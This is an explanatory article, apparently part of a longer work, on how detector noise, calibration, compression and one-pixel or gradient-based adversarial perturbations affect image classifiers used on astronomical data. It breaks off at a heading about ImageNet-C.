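# How small pixel changes and compression affect image classifiers in scientific data pipelines

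## How a scientific image reaches a classifier and what alters its pixels on the way

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort galaxies into spirals and ellipticals, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Their input is a grid of pixel values. In scientific work, a detector records light imperfectly, software corrects the recorded values, and storage often discards some of the information before the image reaches the network.

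A *perturbation* is any difference between the pixel values the instrument recorded, or should have recorded, and those the classifier receives. *Corruptions* are perturbations not designed to mislead the classifier, such as noise, blur, compression error or a faulty pixel. Robustness researchers measure how often such changes alter the predicted class. How large a change looks to a person is a poor predictor of whether it will alter the class, so it helps to know what each stage of a pipeline does to the pixel values.

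Astronomers document these stages in unusual detail. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, whose 3.2-gigapixel camera will photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years, has published its software and the order of the steps the software applies to each exposure. Its images are therefore a good example to follow from the telescope to the classifier.

### From light to stored integers

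The atmosphere and the optics blur the image before the detector records it, spreading every point of light into a small patch whose shape is called the point spread function (PSF). The image that lands on the detector is the true scene with each point replaced by a copy of the PSF, scaled to the point's brightness. Detail finer than the PSF merges, although the total light stays the same. The PSF changes from night to night and across the field of view, so the software for Rubin's survey, LSST, fits a separate PSF model for each detector chip (*The LSST Science Pipelines Software*, 2026).

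Optics also alter brightness. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) catalogues camera faults for a spacecraft that would steer by its cameras near a comet or asteroid. The faults include dust, stray light, ageing lenses (treated as added blur) and vignetting, the darkening of an image towards its edges. In natural vignetting, brightness is proportional to the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the optical axis, so a source 30 degrees off axis delivers about 56 per cent of the light it would deliver at the centre.

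The detector in Rubin's camera is a CCD, a silicon chip whose pixels convert photons into electrons and hold them until the exposure ends. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures of one source give different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a pixel collects 100 photons on average, its count fluctuates by about 10, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. With a tenth of the exposure, it collects 10 photons on average and the count fluctuates by about 3.2, so the ratio falls by a factor of √10, to about 3.2.

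Light from the sky adds to this photon noise and is one of the CCD noise sources listed in *A telescope control and scheduling system for the Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer* (2020). Suppose the sky sends another 300 photons into the same pixel. Software can subtract the average sky level and recover a signal of 100, but the fluctuation is now the square root of 400, or 20, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only 5. Dark current, which consists of electrons released by heat in the silicon, has the same effect.

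Readout noise arises after the exposure ends, when the electronics shift the charge to an amplifier and measure it. Each measurement carries a random error that does not depend on the exposure time. *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015) reports that this error was as high as 500 electrons in early astronomical CCDs, but is about 3 in the best later CCDs and about 1 in the best CMOS sensors. The squares of independent errors add, so with 3 electrons of readout noise and one electron per photon, the 100-photon pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100/√109, or 9.6, and the 10-photon pixel has 10/√19, or 2.3. A short exposure therefore lowers the ratio in faint pixels more than the square-root rule predicts.

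Readout leaves systematic errors too. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026), which documents the observatory's first release of real images, traces them along the signal chain. Some charge lags behind as it moves between pixels. Signals leak from one amplifier's cable into another's (crosstalk). The last circuit adds a constant offset, the bias, and rounds the voltage to an integer. A simpler model, from *Commissioning and improvements of the instrumentation and launch of the scientific exploitation* (2020), about a small Italian observatory, puts the main terms into one equation for the stored value *s* of a pixel:

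*s* = *B* + *tD* + *tGI* + *N*

*B* is the bias, *t* the exposure time, *D* the dark current, *G* the pixel's sensitivity, *I* the light that reaches it and *N* the noise that no correction can remove.

The equation leaves out cosmic rays and defective pixels because they affect individual pixels. Cosmic rays are fast particles that free electrons as they cross the chip, leaving a bright spot or a short track. Defective pixels read too high, too low, erratically or not at all. Gallon and colleagues describe a common type, the "hot" pixel, as one that radiation has damaged, so that its reading rises with exposure time even in the dark. A fault in the readout circuits can wipe out a whole row or column. The number of pixels that fail depends heavily on the detector and its radiation dose.

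In a colour camera, a defect in one pixel usually spreads to its neighbours. Each pixel sits behind a filter of a single colour, and software fills in the other two colours from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicing. The simplest method copies a defect into the pixels above, below, left and right, so a one-pixel fault becomes a small cross before the camera writes its file.

### What calibration changes

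Calibration solves the equation for *I*. Astronomers measure *B* from exposures of zero length, *D* from exposures in darkness and *G* from "flat" exposures of an evenly lit surface or the twilight sky. They then compute *I* = (*s* − *B* − *tD*)/(*tG*). The noise term remains and goes through the same division, so a pixel with half the normal sensitivity ends up with the right average brightness but twice the readout noise. The calibration frames also add noise. *Deep imaging of the galaxy Malin 2 shows new faint structures* (2025) skipped the dark correction because the detector's dark current was negligible and subtracting a measurement of it would have made the images noisier.

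Rubin's version has sixteen steps, compared with three in the simple equation. The first step adds a random fraction of a unit to each integer to reduce the effects of rounding. Later steps correct for crosstalk and lagging charge, subtract bias and dark current, fill in defects and divide by the flat field.

Filling in defects is the step that most clearly invents data. A pixel that receives more charge than it can hold, or than the electronics can count, gives no usable brightness value. In the Malin 2 images, the astronomers masked everything above 65,500 units, just below the largest number 16 bits can store. The pipeline in *CFHT MegaCam Two Deep Fields Imaging Survey (2DFIS) I* (2026) flags saturated and defective pixels, replaces them with values interpolated from their neighbours, and records the replacement and its cause in a separate mask. The interpolated values are probably close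 to the truth on empty sky but may be well off in the core of a galaxy, where brightness changes steeply from pixel to pixel.

The right set of corrections depends on the use. *Early Telescope Throughput Results from the Collimated Beam Projector* (2026) reports how much light gets through Rubin's optics. For these measurements, the team switched off division by the flat and interpolation. Dividing by the flat would have erased the differences between chips that they wanted to measure, and interpolating would have distorted the total charge in partly saturated spots. Two sets of "calibrated" images from one telescope can therefore differ because of the correction settings.

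The order of processing steps also matters. A cosmic-ray hit is usually sharper than any star because it never passed through the atmosphere or the optics, so software can recognise it by its poor fit to the PSF. But if the pipeline blurs the image first, which astronomers do to match two exposures before subtracting one from the other, the hit takes on the shape of a star and the software may catalogue it as one. *Evidence of Halo Microlensing in M31*, a search for brief brightenings of stars in the Andromeda galaxy, describes this problem.

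After these repairs, Rubin's software estimates the sky level in squares of 128 by 128 pixels, fits a smooth surface through the estimates and subtracts it. The software treats everything that isn't part of a detected source as sky, so a faint glow can be background in a single exposure and part of a galaxy in a deeper one. To combine exposures, the software resamples each onto a common grid, where every new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. It then averages the resampled exposures, rejecting values that appear in only one. Resampling gives neighbouring pixels some of the same noise, so the noise in the combined image has a different texture from the noise in a raw frame, even where the noise level is the same.

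### Compression, decoding and scaling

Many pipelines compress image files to save space. Lossless compression returns the exact pixel values. *Lossy compression* discards some information to make files smaller still, so the decoded pixels differ from the originals. The most familiar lossy format is JPEG, which the International Telecommunication Union published as Recommendation T.81 in 1992.

A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and, for ordinary 8-bit images, subtracts 128 from each value so that the numbers centre on zero. For a colour image it first separates brightness from colour, and usually keeps the colour at reduced resolution. It then applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values *s*(*x*, *y*) of a block as 64 coefficients:

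*S*(*u*, *v*) = ¼ *C*(*u*) *C*(*v*) Σ Σ *s*(*x*, *y*) cos[(2*x*+1)*u*π/16] cos[(2*y*+1)*v*π/16]

Both sums run from 0 to 7, *C*(0) is 1/√2, and every other *C* is 1. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern in the block, from broad gradients at low *u* and *v* to fine texture at high *u* and *v*. Up to this point, the only losses are tiny rounding errors.

The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which discards information. For example, a coefficient of 37 with a step size of 16 gives about 2.3, which the file stores as 2. The decoder multiplies 2 by 16 and obtains 32, and the difference of 5 cannot be recovered. A final stage packs the integers without further loss. It stores long runs of zeros very compactly, which accounts for much of the reduction in file size.

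The first entry in ITU's example brightness table is 16, and it applies to the coefficient with *u* = *v* = 0. By the formula, this coefficient is eight times the block's average, so a value of 37 means an average of 4.6 above mid-grey. Since 37/16 rounds to 2, the coefficient decodes as 32 and the average as 4.0. If a neighbouring block has a coefficient of 41, 41/16 rounds to 3, so its coefficient decodes as 48 and its average as 6.0. The two averages differed by half a grey level before compression and now differ by two. The whole jump falls along the straight border between the blocks, which is how heavily compressed JPEGs get their square pattern.

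Fine texture suffers more than brightness, because the quantization table generally has larger steps for higher frequencies and natural images have small coefficients there. In a sample block from a Stanford tutorial, the first row of coefficients is 92, 3, −9, −7, 3, −1, 0, 2 before quantization and 90, 0, −7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 after decoding. A network that relies on fine texture loses some of the information it uses, while a person may notice no change. ITU's tables come from experiments on human vision, and according to the standard, halving all the steps usually makes the result almost indistinguishable from the source to human viewers.

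A *quality factor* sets the step sizes. In the free software of the Independent JPEG Group (IJG), it is a number up to 100 that scales the example tables. A setting of 50 leaves the tables as printed. At the default of 75, the steps are half the printed size, so 37 becomes 40 with a step of 8. At 10, they are five times the printed size, and 37 becomes 0. Even a setting of 100 leaves some rounding error. The number is not a percentage, and because ITU prescribes no particular table, quality 75 in another program may mean different steps. JPEG controls the error in each coefficient, whereas some compressors for scientific arrays guarantee a limit on the error of each decoded value.

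JPEG 2000, a later standard common in medical and scientific archives, replaces the cosine transform with a wavelet transform. *The JPEG 2000 Still Image Compression Standard* (Skodras, Christopoulos and Ebrahimi, 2001) describes an encoder that processes the image whole or in tiles of any chosen size. The encoder uses a pair of short filters to split each image or tile into a half-resolution version and the detail needed to restore full resolution. It then splits the half-resolution version the same way, several times over. In lossy mode, it rounds the resulting coefficients much as JPEG does. A lossless mode uses filters that a decoder can reverse exactly.

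JPEG 2000 does not divide an image into 8-by-8 blocks, so it leaves no block edges. Rounding away weak detail blurs the image, and coarse rounding near a sharp boundary leaves faint ripples beside it, known as ringing. *Perceptual Blur and Ringing Metrics* treats blur and ringing as the typical JPEG 2000 faults. In an example from WhyDoMath's teaching page *Image Compression*, an enlarged corner of a photograph has visible blocks in the JPEG version at 2.7 bits per pixel and none in the JPEG 2000 version at 2.2.

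Before the network can use the decoded image, software usually resizes it to a fixed number of pixels, again by taking weighted sums of neighbours, and different programs use different weights. The software also rescales the brightness. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) prepared simulated galaxy images by clipping the darkest and brightest 0.1 per cent of pixel values and then applying the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear for small values and grows more slowly for large ones. This makes both the faint outer structure and the noise around it easier to see.

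Scaling can spread a fault in one pixel to the whole image. Suppose a program divides each galaxy image by its brightest pixel. One hot pixel ten times brighter than the galaxy's centre then pushes the whole galaxy into the bottom tenth of the range and changes every value that reaches the network. Clipping the brightest 0.1 per cent of pixels guards against a lone hot pixel. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, however, it clips only ten values, which is too few to deal with a dead column that reads as full brightness.

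### What the classifier computes

Most classifiers that scientists use on images are convolutional neural networks or descend from them. Such a network slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. One grid may give large sums at vertical edges and another at bright spots. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many passes through labelled images so that the correct class gets a higher score.

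The smaller of the two networks that Ćiprijanović and colleagues use has three such layers. After each one, the network sets negative sums to zero, rescales the values and keeps only the largest in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Each later layer works on the previous layer's output, so its sums depend on a wider patch of the original image than those of the layer before. A change to one pixel alters nine sums for each 3-by-3 grid of weights in the first layer, and the change can spread through the later layers.

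This process reduces the image to a list of 256 numbers, called its *embedding*. The latent space is the set of all possible embeddings, and images that the network treats alike lie close together in it. The last layer computes a *score* for each class (here spiral, elliptical and merging galaxy) as a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The *margin* is the correct class's score minus the highest of the other scores. If a network gives a spiral galaxy scores of 2.1 for spiral, 1.8 for elliptical and −0.5 for merging, the margin is 0.3 and the prediction is right. If a perturbation then lowers the spiral score by 0.2 and raises the elliptical score by 0.2, the margin becomes −0.1 and the network classifies the galaxy as elliptical. Such a change of predicted class is a *flip*. A flip can also correct a wrong prediction, so the change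 in accuracy doesn't show how many predictions flipped. If compression makes 30 predictions in a thousand wrong and corrects 25 others, accuracy falls by half a percentage point although 55 predictions have changed.

Rubin's pipeline includes a classifier that separates real changes in the sky from artefacts. It takes three cutouts around each candidate: the new image, an older reference image and the difference between them. It outputs a single number from 0 to 1, higher for candidates more likely to be real, and astronomers choose the threshold for treating a candidate as real. Whether a pixel change flips the classification therefore depends on that threshold as well as on the pixels. The classifier does not receive the mask that records repaired pixels, though the pipeline uses the mask earlier to discard the worst detections.

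*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it works on. For example, the images in Rubin's first data preview with real observations come from a small commissioning camera with chips from one manufacturer, which astronomers calibrated on the twilight sky. The full camera has chips from two manufacturers and a dedicated screen for its flats. The survey images would therefore differ in noise and artefacts from the preview images used to train a classifier, even if every exposure were faultless by the standards of its own camera. A corruption can also cause distribution shift if it affects all the new images and few of the old ones.

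### The worst change and the usual change

A tester can check whether a small change matters in two ways. The first is to set a limit, for instance that only one pixel may change, and have a program search for the permitted change that lowers the margin most. The result is the *worst-case perturbation* for that image and limit. The second is to apply the changes that the pipeline actually makes, at the strength and frequency at which they occur, and count the flips.

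A single changed pixel may be able to flip a prediction even though a random hit rarely does. Suppose that in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a bright spike flips the prediction at only five positions. A search finds one of the five, and the tester reports that a single pixel can flip this image. A cosmic ray that lands at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting one of them. Both statements are correct, but only the 1 in 2,000 figure helps an observatory estimate how many of its classifications cosmic rays spoil. The observatory also needs to know how often cosmic rays hit a cutout and how many of those hits remain after the repairs.

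If no change within a set limit can flip an image's classification, then no corruption within that limit can either, though the converse does not hold. But many corruptions exceed the limits that testers set. Photon noise alters practically every pixel, so a guarantee about single-pixel changes does not cover a shorter exposure. Ćiprijanović and colleagues use a one-pixel search as a proxy for several faults, including compression, readout errors, cosmic rays and dead pixels. The proxy resembles a cosmic-ray hit or a dead pixel much more closely than it resembles JPEG compression, which shifts all 64 pixels of a block together, most of them only slightly.

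Real corruptions also repeat across images, unlike randomly drawn ones. A defective pixel is at the same place on the detector in every exposure, and the same compression quality factor applies to every file in an archive. If such a change lowers the classifier's margin for one class of object, it does so repeatedly, and a larger sample will not average the error away.

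## The one-pixel attack and why small changes flip predictions

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai searched for single pixels whose change flips a neural network's prediction. Researchers call such a search an attack because someone could use it to mislead a classifier, but it also works as a measurement. Later papers quote the results that one pixel flips about 68 per cent of images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and about 16 per cent of images from ImageNet, a far larger set with 1,000 classes. Both numbers appear in the original paper, but they come from narrower tests than the later papers suggest, and neither is the probability that a stray defect flips a prediction.

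### The limit and the search

To limit a perturbation, a tester needs a measure of its size. The usual measures are four norms, each computed from the list of changes to the pixel values:

- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
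- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

Su and colleagues allowed their attack to change one pixel (an L0 norm of 1) to any valid colour. The successful changes were large, moving each of the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 158 units on a scale from 0 to 255, depending on the network.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues searched them with *differential evolution*, a method that improves a set of guesses by combining them. Each guess is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The program starts with 400 random guesses. In each round it makes 400 new ones, each by adding half the difference between two guesses to a third. It then compares each new guess with one old guess and keeps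 whichever gives the wrong class the higher probability. As the guesses gather around promising pixels, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps. It ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if the wrong class becomes probable enough.

The attack needs only the network's class probabilities, not its weights. It tried between 12,400 and 25,600 altered versions of each image on average, a tiny fraction of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no one-pixel change works, and the true share of images whose prediction one pixel can flip may be higher than reported.

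### What the 68 and 16 per cent stand for

To measure the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and drew 500 images for each from Kaggle's version of the test set. They ran nine searches per image, one towards each of the other classes, and counted a success if any search worked. The 68.36 per cent in the paper's abstract is the mean of the three networks' success rates.

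The Kaggle version contains 300,000 images, many of them rotated, blurred, clipped or modified with a few bad pixels. The sample also included images that the networks misclassified before the attack. When Su and colleagues repeated the test using only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the attack's success rates fell by about half or more.

| Network | Kaggle images, search | Kaggle images, random pixels | Original test set, search |
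|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Cleaner images and the stricter selection probably account for much of the drop. The team also altered the networks slightly and shortened some of the searches, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. For intact, correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, about 30 per cent is a better single figure than 68.

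The ImageNet figure of 16 per cent represents 24 of 150 images, all tested on one network, AlexNet, which classified only 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 11 to 23 per cent. The search had the same maximum length as on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have flipped more predictions. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes a 70.97 per cent success rate at 97.47 per cent confidence to the same paper, but these figures probably come from an earlier draft.

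Su and colleagues also tested a random baseline, which repeatedly gave a random pixel a random colour and kept the best attempt. On two of the three networks, this flipped more than 40 per cent of the Kaggle images, so damaging pixels are fairly common there. But the paper describes 100 attempts per image and also mentions a budget of 80,000 evaluations, so readers can't work out how often a single random change flips a prediction.

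In a follow-up study, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) searched 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for one-pixel changes that flip the prediction. The search succeeded on 33 per cent of the images with a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and on 59 per cent with the older LeNet. They then applied each successful colour change to a random pixel of the same image, which flipped the prediction only 3.1 per cent of the time on the ResNet and 4.9 per cent on LeNet. If the images that resisted the search also resist randomly placed changes, one such change flips about 1 per cent of all the ResNet's predictions and 3 per cent of LeNet's. Even these rates assume a colour already chosen for its effect, in an image so small that one pixel is about a thousandth of the picture.

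### How far a change moves the margin

Calculus gives a first estimate of the effect of a perturbation. Let *m* be the margin, let δᵢ be the change to pixel *i*, and let the sensitivity *g*ᵢ be the rate at which the margin changes as that pixel changes. For small changes,

Δ*m* ≈ *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*ₙδₙ

and a correct prediction flips when the margin falls by more than *m*.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term lowers the margin most, by ε|*g*ᵢ|, when its pixel changes by the full ε in the harmful direction. In the worst case every pixel changes this way, and the terms together lower the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the sensitivities.

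If the changes are instead random noise, independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, some terms raise the margin and others lower it. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of Δ*m* is σ times the L2 norm of the sensitivities.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Each pixel's sensitivity is either 0.01 or −0.01, with both signs present, and the margin is 0.5. The L1 norm of the sensitivities is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and their L2 norm is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The table compares three perturbations of this image.

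| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01, each in the harmful direction | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | −1.0 |
| Every pixel by 0.01, each in a random direction | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | typically ±0.01 |
| One pixel by the full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 at worst |

Only the worst-case change flips the prediction. The random change is the same size by all four norms but moves the margin only a hundredth as far, because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel. Knowing the size of a corruption therefore helps little in predicting the damage unless one also knows its direction.

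Many real corruptions fall between these extremes. Blur removes fine detail from every image in much the same way, and a compressor's rounding errors depend on the picture. Suppose such a corruption moves 55 per cent of the pixels by 0.01 in the harmful direction and 45 per cent by the same amount in the helpful one. The margin falls by 0.1, ten times the typical effect of random noise, even though the pattern would look almost random. If 75 per cent of the pixels move in the harmful direction and the rest in the helpful one, the margin reaches zero.

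The first-order formula is exact for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. A result in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the smallest limit on the change to each pixel that still allows a flip, which is the score divided by the L1 norm of the weights. In the example, this is 0.5/100 = 0.005, slightly more than one grey level of an 8-bit image.

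### Why one pixel can be enough

By the same arithmetic, changing one pixel of average sensitivity shifts the margin by only a fiftieth of the amount needed to flip the prediction. One pixel can flip it only if its sensitivity is far above average, or if a large change to it shifts the margin much more than its sensitivity implies.

Vargas and Su found signs that sensitivity is usually concentrated in a small patch of the image. When they moved a successful change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it still worked 31 per cent of the time on the ResNet and 33 per cent on LeNet, roughly seven to ten times as often as at a random pixel. They attribute this to convolution, in which neighbouring pixels feed many of the same sums.

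They also traced the influence of a changed pixel through the ResNet by comparing each layer's output with and without the change. In one successful case, the influence grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last convolutional layer's grid. Some changes that failed to flip the prediction spread just as far, so a wide spread inside the network is a poor sign of a flip. One of these failed changes cut the network's confidence from 99 to 52 per cent, and another cut it only from 100 to 99.

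Newer measurements show that the response is also strongly nonlinear. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the first-order prediction with the true change in margin when one pixel jumps to an extreme colour, in images where a search has already altered some pixels. The correlation between the two was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robustness-tested models. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, no better than guessing. The predictions were least reliable for the most sensitive pixels. On two of the ImageNet networks, single-pixel changes to the top 0.1 per cent were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

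The effect of adding one changed pixel and restoring another still matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 or more. The formula therefore seems to fail mainly because a change across a pixel's full range is too large for it, and less because pixels interact. Sensitivity maps, which many researchers use to show which pixels influence a network, are therefore a weak guide to which hot pixel would do harm.

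### Many small effects that add up

In the first-order formula, the worst-case change in the output grows with the number of pixels, even when each pixel's change is too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this is the main cause of fragility. They argued that networks are too linear because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Researchers had previously attributed the fragility to extreme nonlinearity.

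Their evidence is that a method based directly on the linear formula works well. The *fast gradient sign method* computes the sensitivity to every pixel once and shifts each pixel by ε in the harmful direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.25 raised the error rate of one neural network to 89.4 per cent and that of a simple linear classifier to 99.9 per cent. A shift this large is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. On a larger ImageNet photograph, a shift of 0.007 was enough to change the predicted class.

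The team also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but these still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of the worst-case images. Training on worst-case images, known as adversarial training, cut the error to 17.9 per cent. Random noise rarely points in the harmful direction, so a network learns little from it about the worst case.

Su and colleagues objected to the linear account because changing one pixel can flip a prediction, without small changes adding up over many pixels. The objection holds for one-pixel changes, and the 2026 correlations strengthen it. It doesn't refute the linear account for slight changes to the whole image, where far more evidence supports the first-order formula.

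### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

The linear account explains how small effects add up, but not why training produces such sensitivities. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces them to the data. The paper defines a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x* and shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change to every image. Some useful features are not robust. They are faint patterns that do predict the class, but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns as readily as it learns ears or wheels.

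To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the images with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained on these images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. In a harder version, they gave all images of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7 per cent.

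A second network learned from the perturbations to classify normal photographs, which it could not have done if they were meaningless quirks of the first network. The experiment is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them. It doesn't show that every flip works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's set of worst-case perturbations, from which a network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights, and distinguishes them from perturbations that add or remove features of the data.

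Another line of work examines how a network stores its features. A layer with 256 numbers can represent more than 256 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. If two directions overlap by 0.3, raising one feature by 1 also raises the reading of the other by 0.3. A perturbation that slightly changes many overlapping features at once can therefore change a reading a lot. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that interference is sufficient but not necessary for fragility.

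The two accounts may describe one process. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data where the researchers had chosen which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. None of this work settles why one-pixel attacks work. Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, perturbed whole images, and a single pixel may not be able to reverse a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels.

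### Errors in noise and errors that a search finds

Testers can add random noise to an image far more easily than they can search for the worst change, so it is useful to know how the two compare in size. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √*d* times as long, by the L2 norm, as the shortest one that flips the prediction, where *d* is the number of input values. This holds if the boundary between the classes is not too curved. In the worked example, the shortest perturbation that flips the prediction has length 0.5, and a random one must have length of about 50. For colour images at the usual ImageNet size, the factor is close to 400.

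Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations between random noise and the worst case. They picked *m* independent directions at random and searched for the smallest combination of them that changes the prediction. In theory, this perturbation should be √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the minimum found by searching all *d* dimensions of the input. On four combinations of network and dataset, with *m* as low as a hundredth of *d*, the measured lengths were on average within 10 per cent of the prediction. A search restricted to 1 per cent of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

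In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the error rate in noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. For a linear classifier, noise of standard deviation σ shifts the margin *m* by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖*g*‖₂, where ‖*g*‖₂ is the L2 norm of the sensitivities. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1 per cent of the time, so if 1 per cent of noisy copies flip, *m* must be 2.33σ‖*g*‖₂. The shortest perturbation that flips the prediction has length *m*/‖*g*‖₂, which is 2.33σ.

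With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this implies an error at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, which is more than twenty times the distance to the error.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images fell near the predicted line. But the formula predicts only the distance to errors of the class that the noise reveals. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246. A search found one at 0.189, but it also found a lemur error at 0.024. Noise tests can therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest error by a factor of ten.

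On this view, worst-case flips are expected because a classifier that makes some mistakes in noise must also make mistakes on nearby images. A theorem about normal distributions supports part of this argument without assuming linearity, but it applies to the distance from typical noisy images, not from the clean original. The link between errors in noise and worst-case flips also weakens for other kinds of image corruption. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarially trained networks handled noise and blur better than ordinary ones but did worse in fog and at low contrast.

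Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a reason to distinguish between kinds of error. They built an artificial classification problem with a known boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, the network's ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people would also find hard. Worst-case errors occurred almost everywhere, often on easy images. When the search for them was limited to images the problem could actually produce, 90 per cent of them disappeared. Training with random noise had a similar effect, which agrees with Ford and colleagues. The result suggests that most worst-case errors lie just outside the set of images a network has learned from, where corruption also puts images.

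### Few-pixel changes in newer networks

Most one-pixel studies still use small images. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, assessed 32 of these studies and criticised their narrow choice of datasets and inconsistent measures of success. They also call for study of vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another. Researchers have not settled whether these networks resist one-pixel changes better than convolutional networks do.

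In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) used differential evolution to change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, rather than one, in resized ImageNet photographs. They compared two conventional classifiers with four models trained on images paired with text. The conventional classifiers were more robust. The most fragile model was ALIGN, the only text-trained model with a convolutional image network. Changing a patch of 16 adjoining pixels, less than 0.02 per cent of the picture, flipped 99 per cent of its predictions. The text-trained transformers did better, but with only one convolutional model in that group, the test can't show whether ALIGN's fragility came from its design or its training. ALIGN also classified only 54 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 81 per cent for the conventional ResNet-50, so many of its margins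 were probably small before the attack.

Attacks that can change more pixels also fool vision transformers. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a search that could change up to 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels reduced the accuracy of XCiT, a vision transformer, to 30.5 per cent on test images. A search that picked pixels at random and kept only the changes that helped the attack reduced it to 40.3 per cent.

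A calculation in the same paper shows why such results are a poor guide to the effects of random damage. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a small image can each lower the margin by the same amount, and that the prediction flips once 10 of them change. Faulty detector elements might change 20 pixels at random positions, but those 20 would include 10 of the 50 at most about once in 70 million draws. A search that moves one changed pixel at a time and keeps every improvement reaches 10 in about 300 steps.

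## ImageNet-C and how robustness is scored

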